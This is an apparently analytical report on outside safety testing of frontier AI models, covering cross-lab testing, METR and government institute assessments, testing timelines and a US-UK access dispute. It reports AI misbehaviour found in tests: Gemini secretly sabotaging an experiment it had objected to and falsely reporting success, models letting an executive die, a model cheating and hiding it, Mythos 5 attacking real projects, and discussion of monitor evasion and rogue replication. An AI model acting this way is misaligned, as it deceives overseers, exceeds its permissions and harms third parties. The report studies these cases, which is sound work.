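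Ehsan, who was writing for investors, listed several reasons a company's lawyers might hesitate. A tester with privileged access learns a competitor's abilities, safeguards and weak points, which trade secret law would normally protect. The tester also collects many of the model's answers, which a company can use to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Testing can also expose a lab to liability. If a rival warns a lab in writing that a model is dangerous, and the lab releases it anyway, anyone who is later harmed can use the warning as evidence in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said the liability would be "enormous".

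Competition law adds another risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September 2026 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI down, and based their complaint on the executives' public statements. Testing a rival's product is very different from agreeing to hold back your own. But if two labs agreed not to release a model until the other had passed it, their agreement would be much closer to what the plaintiffs describe. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The exemption is narrow and might not cover a full programme of mutual testing.

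None of these risks explains the collapse very well. The draft excluded unreleased models, which protected most of the trade secrets. It also barred the labs from keeping data, to prevent distillation, though neither could easily have checked that the other complied. Both labs already accept written warnings from METR and other evaluators, which create the same paper trail. Antitrust lawyers would presumably worry least about tests of products already on the market.

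It seems more likely that the deal offered the labs too little, though nobody involved has confirmed this. It would have given each lab little more than a paying customer gets, and it would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in internal testing. Independent evaluators could test more deeply without either lab handing anything to a competitor. By 15 September OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But two weeks later, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with third parties on testing.

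Ehsan thinks mutual testing can last only if a law requires it of every lab, since at present the first lab to join takes on liability that the others avoid by staying out. But such a law would burden small companies more than large ones, which can more easily absorb the expense of testing. Two dominant labs that certify each other could also keep newcomers out without making anyone much safer.

### Testing without permission

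Labs still test their rivals' released models, because they don't need an agreement to do so. In June 2025, before the joint results came out, Anthropic published experiments in which it put models from several companies into a fictional firm and gave them reasons to act against an executive. Fortune (2025) reported that, in a set-up Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die.

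A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported new simulations on models from six companies. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment, but its team had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it replaced a file that the training depended on with one full of zeros. The training finished normally but didn't have the intended effect, and the model reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, once.

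The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the runs, so Claude wasn't judging Claude. They also warned, with good reason, against ranking models by these rates. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of secret interference runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never secretly interfered in those runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might have failed in a version they never tried. If the exercise had been reciprocal, Google's researchers could have looked for the scenario in which Claude does worst.

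### Microsoft, tester and shareholder

Microsoft is an unusual rival because it also invests in its competitors. It builds its own models, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI work, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in one quarter of 2026. It also sells OpenAI's models to its customers.

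Microsoft has a red team that tests OpenAI's models before release. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported the team's conclusion that the reasoning version had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. The team had tried to get the model to write malware and automate fraud, among other things.

Microsoft has good reason to test the model properly, since the banks and hospitals that buy it will complain if something goes wrong. But it has much less reason to publish bad news, which would lower the value of its shares and delay a product it wants to sell. The red team's work may well be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but its praise in a system card is weak evidence for anyone else. A public warning from Microsoft about an OpenAI model would be far more convincing, because it would go against Microsoft's financial interests.

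## Outside assessments before a model is released

OpenAI and Anthropic did not share unreleased models in their exchange, but both let independent evaluators test such models, usually in the last few weeks before release. In a typical case, OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these dates and many others from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the searching.

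### From first contact to published report

The lab and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will look for. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement so that the lab can share confidential information, and then uses its own methods to test for the dangers it knows best.

METR looks for two abilities, according to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the next OpenAI model it tested. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which a model acquires money and computers and keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. METR thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably low as long as models have neither ability. It leaves biological weapons to other evaluators. For GPT-5, METR also asked whether a model could sabotage the lab that built it, but it dropped that question for Codex-Max, partly because a convincing answer might require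 working much more closely with OpenAI.

Next the evaluator asks for the versions of the model it needs. SecureBio asks for one snapshot as close as possible to the finished product and another without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio thinks its access fell short, it says so in its public report. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints, some of its own test results and, for several organisations, the model's written reasoning. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that this extra access and better methods had let METR evaluate the model more meaningfully than earlier ones.

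An evaluator also needs facts that it can't get by testing the model. Starting with GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, that it knew of no evidence against METR's results, and that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these answers were true without verifying them, so its conclusion depends on their accuracy.

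METR's main measurement is the "time horizon", the length of software task that a model would complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. In the version used for Codex-Max, the model attempted 170 tasks, and METR had an estimate of each task's length, mostly from contractors who had done the work. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fitted a curve to the results and read the time horizon from it. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 26 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR also had an AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning. The monitor caught many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

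A lab's next model can do harm before anyone outside has seen it, so METR also makes a forecast. For Codex-Max, it estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the forecast, a pessimistic figure, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either danger requires, and concluded that the risk was very low unless progress suddenly sped up.

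The dates in that report also show how little time an assessment can leave for undisturbed testing. METR received a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 10 November OpenAI answered the most important questions on the checklist, and the next day it told METR that the newer checkpoint was final. On 12 November OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

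The lab then reviews the draft. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Codex-Max, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request. SecureBio lets labs ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. The lab then usually puts a summary in its system card, and the evaluator may publish its own longer report. METR published its report on GPT-5 the day the model was released.

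OpenAI had six days between METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 and the release. That is enough time for a lab to tighten a filter, but probably not to retrain a model. If the results had been seriously bad, OpenAI would have had to either postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

### What outsiders can do besides testing

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5, which is only one of the ways in which labs use outsiders. OpenAI divides the work into three forms: independent evaluation, methodology review, and probing by subject-matter experts. The Frontier Model Forum divides it by purpose instead, into confirmation of the lab's own assessment, robustness (testing by other methods) and supplementation of the lab's skills or staff. The two lists mostly fit together:

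| Forum's function | What the outsider does | OpenAI's form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Runs the lab's tests again | None | None named by OpenAI |
| Confirmation | Checks whether the lab's tests measure the right thing | Methodology review | Review of the gpt-oss tests |
| Confirmation | Checks the whole argument from evidence to conclusion | None | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
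| Robustness | Runs its own tests | Independent evaluation | METR on GPT-5 |
| Robustness | Attacks the safeguards | Red teaming, which OpenAI counts separately | Microsoft on GPT-5 |
| Supplementation | Contributes specialist knowledge or extra hands | Expert probing | Biology experts on ChatGPT Agent |

Expert probing could go in more than one row of the table, because the biology experts used their own scenarios and so also tested the model by a different method.

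Both gaps in OpenAI's list are in confirmation. The Forum recommends rerunning a lab's tests when a result is surprising or close to a threshold, for instance when a model falls just below the lab's limit for automating AI research. A second run can expose coding errors, or scores that change a lot when someone rewords the prompt slightly. But the outsider needs nearly the same version of the model and a complete record of the original procedure, which labs may not want to share. Even then, the scores won't match exactly, because models don't give the same answer every time.

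Reviewing a lab's methods is cheaper than testing the model directly, and it catches different mistakes. A reviewer can ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real hacking ability or just skill at puzzles, but won't notice a bug in the scoring program. Review is most useful early, while the lab can still change the tests.

The Forum suggests that a light check may be enough for a model far from any threshold, with more outside testing for one that comes close. This is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators, but it makes the amount of outside testing depend on the lab's own measurement. If a lab badly underestimates how close its model is to a threshold, the model will get too little outside testing.

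### How long evaluators get

Evaluators and labs publish testing times for only some models. The table gives a selection, and the last column shows who stated the figure.

| Model | Date | Evaluator | Time | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
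| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | METR |

The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, says that at least 20 are often necessary for a substantially new system. METR received the first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 working days before the release, but had to report its preliminary results on the 17th of those days. All the other evaluators in the table had much less time.

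Testers complained to Axios in July 2026 that they were getting less time to test models. The table doesn't show a steady decline, since METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with any later model listed, but it is consistent with a decline since GPT-5, which had the longest testing time. The evaluators had different jobs, so their times aren't directly comparable, and labs that disclose nothing may be giving testers less time.

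The figures can also be too high or too low. miclchen warns that access seven days before a launch doesn't mean seven days of testing. Even the people involved count differently. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days of work and METR reported three weeks.

METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member who tracks the models' research abilities. METR's own tests were a small supplement, so the ten days it had with the model matter less than they seem to. With more time, METR could have run more tests, but it could not have checked the 212 scores unless Anthropic had also supplied the means.

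### The shortage of evaluators and tests

Few organisations can do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum has said, and the same few assess models for one lab after another. METR published assessments of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 from 22 September. In October and November, METR published two long-range reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk. Labs have given METR free use of their models, but it accepts no payment for this work, so it can't hire more people by charging labs.

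Evaluators are also running out of tests hard enough to show a model's limits. In June 2026, METR briefly tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) found no upper limit. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. This was a judgement about the model's weaknesses, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

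Hard tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 30 of them for a test would therefore cost $1.5 million to $3 million, not including the cost of building the test.

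One lab told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save money by letting the model probe other people's systems. Axios published the story a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

Old benchmarks don't solve the problem, because the best models score so highly on them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when everybody scores 95%, companies may be training their models on the benchmark. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks private and comparing a model's results on them with its results on the shared tasks. It also reports only overall scores, so a lab can't work out which questions to train on. Both precautions are worth having, though the private tasks take extra work to write and maintain.

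More staff and money would help with all of this, but a lab can give an evaluator another two weeks without training anyone or buying exploits. The delay means losing two weeks of sales or its lead over a rival.

### Reviewing the lab's own argument

When outside reviewers lack the time or the tests to reach their own conclusion, they can examine how the lab reached its conclusion. They list the lab's claims, ask what evidence supports each one, and look for weak steps and unstated assumptions. A good reviewer can find that the lab's conclusion doesn't follow from its test results, even when those results are all accurate.

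OpenAI used a narrow version of this method for its downloadable model gpt-oss. It asked outside reviewers whether its staff had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous during testing. If they hadn't, a reassuring result would have meant little, because a more skilled attacker could make the model more dangerous than the staff had. OpenAI gave the reviewers records of the test runs and details of the training, and asked for structured recommendations. The reviewers pointed out gaps that mattered to the release decision, and OpenAI changed the final training process in response.

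This review was unusually useful because OpenAI asked for advice while it could still redo the experiments, and before it released a model that it could not recall once people had downloaded it. But the reviewers depended on OpenAI to run the revised tests, so the review gives good reason to trust the design of the tests and less reason to trust every result.

Anthropic has also opened its broader arguments about risk to outside review. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, which agreed that the risk was low. METR was more critical of a later report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe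 by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

By August 2026 the argument had become more elaborate. Anthropic made eight main claims, some with several subclaims, in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026). It argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It also argued that its monitoring and other protections would probably prevent most of the remaining faults from causing a catastrophe.

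Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

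Anthropic and METR gave the same answer about July 2026, but METR's reasoning is much less reassuring about 2027 because it relies on the model's limited ability. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, the next model may inherit them, but if it is safe because it can't yet cause a catastrophe, each improvement reduces that protection.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company later promised evaluators. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

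Two weeks later METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. That finding is more awkward than a complaint about the quality of an argument, because labs tie their promises to such thresholds. However, METR published the review in November, almost four months after that date.

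### Has an outside finding ever changed a release?

OpenAI says that outside assessments have "shaped deployment decisions". Its best example is gpt-oss, where outside advice changed the tests. It also considered the biology experts' scores when deciding to release ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It does not name any model that it held back or withdrew because of an independent evaluator's findings.

The clearest warning on record came in the spring of 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. That May, Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version, which it said had improved. Apollo's warning may well have added to the pressure for a fix, but Anthropic already had reason to make one because its own staff had seen similar problems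 in the early snapshot.

Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments and decided not to provide a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February. The missing assessment does not mean the model did badly, but a lab that required an outside assessment before release would have had to wait.

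Unfavourable results have not stopped releases either. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools. The cheating was so frequent that METR didn't trust its own measurement of the model's ability. METR also saw signs that the model concealed misbehaviour. It nevertheless believed, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI released the model to the public in July, after a limited preview that the US government, not METR, had requested.

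METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it reasoned that if OpenAI's staff could catch a model cheating and were willing to tell METR, they would probably catch something worse. This argument is reasonable as long as models misbehave openly. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

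Outsiders have had more visible influence on what labs write. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public version to match the later one. In May, METR (2026) expected similar changes to the report on automated research. But Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, so the reviews could only improve how Anthropic explained a decision it had already made.

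Labs sometimes delay models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own decision and did not credit it to any outside evaluator.

There is no publicly known case yet of an independent evaluator's verdict stopping a finished model that the lab wanted to sell, but this doesn't show that labs disregard outside warnings. In its published assessments of GPT-5, Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, METR judged each time that the models were unlikely to have the dangerous abilities it was looking for, so going ahead after those results didn't mean ignoring a warning. A lab may also fix a problem quietly after a phone call, without the public ever hearing of it. METR itself tells readers not to treat its evaluations as formal oversight.

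Waiting until a model is about to be released may also be too late, as the Hugging Face attack suggested and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued. METR had reached a related conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol a month before OpenAI disclosed that attack. It wrote that an evaluator trying to find out whether models are merely learning to evade a lab's monitors would need deep access to the lab's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release assessment doesn't provide.

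## Government institutes as testers

Britain and the United States each have a public institute that tests frontier models. Their staff work much as METR's do. A lab gives them access to a model shortly before its release, and they report what they find. But they answer to a government, which can give them secret intelligence and public money but has its own interests. Those interests interfered with testing in September 2026, when the White House asked American labs to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them.

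### The two institutes and their agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department. It has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the renamed body to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it continued testing models.

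CAISI receives models under memoranda of understanding. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when the department said the two older agreements now reflected directives from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI action plan. The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. xAI had reported little outside testing before it signed.

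The United States has a second, more secretive scheme. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary 30-day review, in which labs can give national security agencies early access to the models best at hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House settled the details in early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what counted as failing.

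The review covers only "closed" models, which the developer keeps under its control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). This limit is odd because a lab can still withdraw a closed model if someone finds a problem later.

### What they test and what they publish

In its first year the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could be misused in chemistry, biology or hacking, harm individuals and society, or act without human oversight. It also tested how strong their safeguards were. It chose models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging roughly by the computing power used to train them. It admitted that this could miss a dangerous model that wasn't at the frontier.

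To cope with tight deadlines, the institute piloted three levels of testing. Automated tests came first and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If the results were surprising, staff spent another week or two trying by hand to get more out of the model. The most worrying cases got full expert red teaming and sometimes studies with human volunteers, which could take several more weeks.

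On that scale, the three working days the institute had with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were enough for the automated tests and little else. The scale is about two years old, and the institute may well work faster now, but it can't speed up a study with human volunteers much.

UK AISI publishes research papers, some results for named models, and Inspect, its software for running tests. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. CAISI has published less about the American models it sees before release than one might expect from its agreements. Its best-known public evaluation is of DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

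Much of the institutes' useful work is finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the lab. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens in models before release. UK AISI also found a way to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards across the test requests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work on capabilities and biological safeguards with "concrete improvements" in the company's systems, but doesn't list the improvements.

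In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. The institute investigated the cause in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran the model through it again, and read the model's reasoning. They also asked the model whether its targets were part of the exercise.

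Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So the model's belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's misbehaviour as important evidence, rather than dismiss it, even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is fake. The model may reach the same convenient conclusion when the situation is real. The study can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built it around one unusual failure.

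### What a state can add

To test whether a model would help an attacker, a tester first has to work out how the attack would go and where attackers get stuck. The UK AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling, and says it often requires highly sensitive information about ways to cause harm and the people who might use them. Suppose an intelligence service knows a group has the materials for a weapon but keeps failing at one step. A government tester can check whether a model helps with that step, while an outside biologist would have to guess which step mattered and could spend weeks testing the wrong one.

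UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Taxpayers fund the institute, whereas METR has to raise its own money. UK AISI has hired good technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

Neither institute can stop a release, but the American government has many powers that CAISI lacks. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic shut off access to both models, and the government later lifted the restriction.

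This is the clearest known case of a government stopping the sale of a frontier model over a security finding. But the Commerce Department itself issued the order, after the model was released, and no public reporting shows that a CAISI test prompted it.

Less formal pressure has also worked. A government request later in June led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, an approach Sam Altman told employees was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable cyber models. The White House called this arrangement voluntary too, but a company that has just seen a rival's product shut down probably doesn't feel entirely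 free to refuse.

### Getting the same answer in three countries

If one government's test is to count in another country, the two countries' testers need to get roughly the same result from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tried this out in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used easy public benchmarks on purpose, because they wanted to learn about joint testing and not about the model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores:

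| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams shared their code, read through the transcripts together, and traced the differences to two details: how each team's program picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's first set-up had marked the model wrong 10.1% of the time instead of 3.8%.

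On the reading test, the problem was instead that the three teams gave the model different instructions. The test included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's answer that is correct) with recall (R, the share of the correct answer that the model gives) using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The other two teams gave it basic instructions, and it scored five to ten points lower.

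Nobody had made a mistake this time. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. A tester worried about skilled attackers should want the American score, but a lab could honestly report the British one and appear safely under a threshold. The network suggested that institutes agree on their methods in advance and report a range of scores for different instructions.

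The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have held the model back in the other languages. The network thought native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

The three teams could sort out their differences because they met every week and shared everything, including the full output of a model that was already public. Doing the same would be much harder for an unreleased model that a lab considers a trade secret, or for a biology test based on classified information. A comparison is also impossible if only one country has the model.

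### The dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of approved American organisations. Anthropic had let American bodies test the model before the launch, but not the UK AI Security Institute. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Britain's Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic.

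OpenAI had not cut off UK AISI at that point, and the institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week. OpenAI itself rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability. But Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the Financial Times' report about Mythos 5.1 caused fears in Britain that Washington would end up as the only reviewer of frontier models.

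On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's account the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, and also gave the reason "Because they’re American companies".

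The security reason makes some sense. A model that can find flaws in software can find them in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those flaws before more people have the model. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and a British tester who found such a flaw would presumably report it. The delay also gave Britain, which uses the same software, less warning.

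The official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That fits the British test of Astra only if American agencies had finished with Astra first. It's also unclear how many models the labs withheld, since Stan named only Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, suggested that the request also covered the models the two labs launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but neither company confirmed this.

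The White House reversed its ban within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the labs could again share unreleased models with Britain. Butcher (2026) relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that this covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it privately. Reuters asked the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

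Narayan confirmed the change the next day. He said he wanted Britain to become one of the hardest countries in the world to attack with AI, and early access helps by giving the government time to prepare. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

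Britain regained access 17 days after Politico's report, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had launched the model at the start of September without a British test. The restored arrangement was still voluntary, so the White House could make the same request again.

### How independent is a government?

The first argument for government testers is financial, since they don't sell models or lose clients when they report bad news. The UK AI Security Institute itself argues that outside testers are legitimate because they have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain can act as an "honest broker" because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

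The Mythos 5 study is evidence that UK AISI can act independently of the companies whose models it tests. The institute published its unflattering findings on 23 October, less than two weeks after Britain had regained access to Anthropic's unreleased models, though it could have waited if it had been anxious to please the company. Publication also drew attention to an accident in the institute's own test. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had objected, but the company carried out its own analysis instead.

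A government has interests beyond the truth about a model, though, and CAISI, a US Commerce Department centre, shows how these can matter. Its best-known published evaluation is of a Chinese competitor's model. The findings may be entirely correct, but the American government wants to win that competition, so a foreign reader has reason to check them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press reported in November that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

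CAISSI is probably CAISI under a new name. The initials stand for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. If so, the main American tester now has an informal channel to the people who decide AI policy. Those people could use it to soften a result or to make sure somebody acts on one. Political control doesn't always favour the labs, since in June the administration was harsher on Anthropic than any independent evaluator has been, but it does make it harder to know whether a decision followed from the test.

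Britain's institute could develop its own conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British companies that sell AI testing, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That job would give the institute a reason to favour tests that British firms are good at, and perhaps to stay on good terms with the labs that might hire those firms.

Secrecy further weakens the case for government testers. Classified knowledge is the best reason to have a state tester, but it also means the public often can't check the most important results. The British institute partly makes up for this by publishing its methods and software, whereas the White House hadn't even published the rules of its own review.

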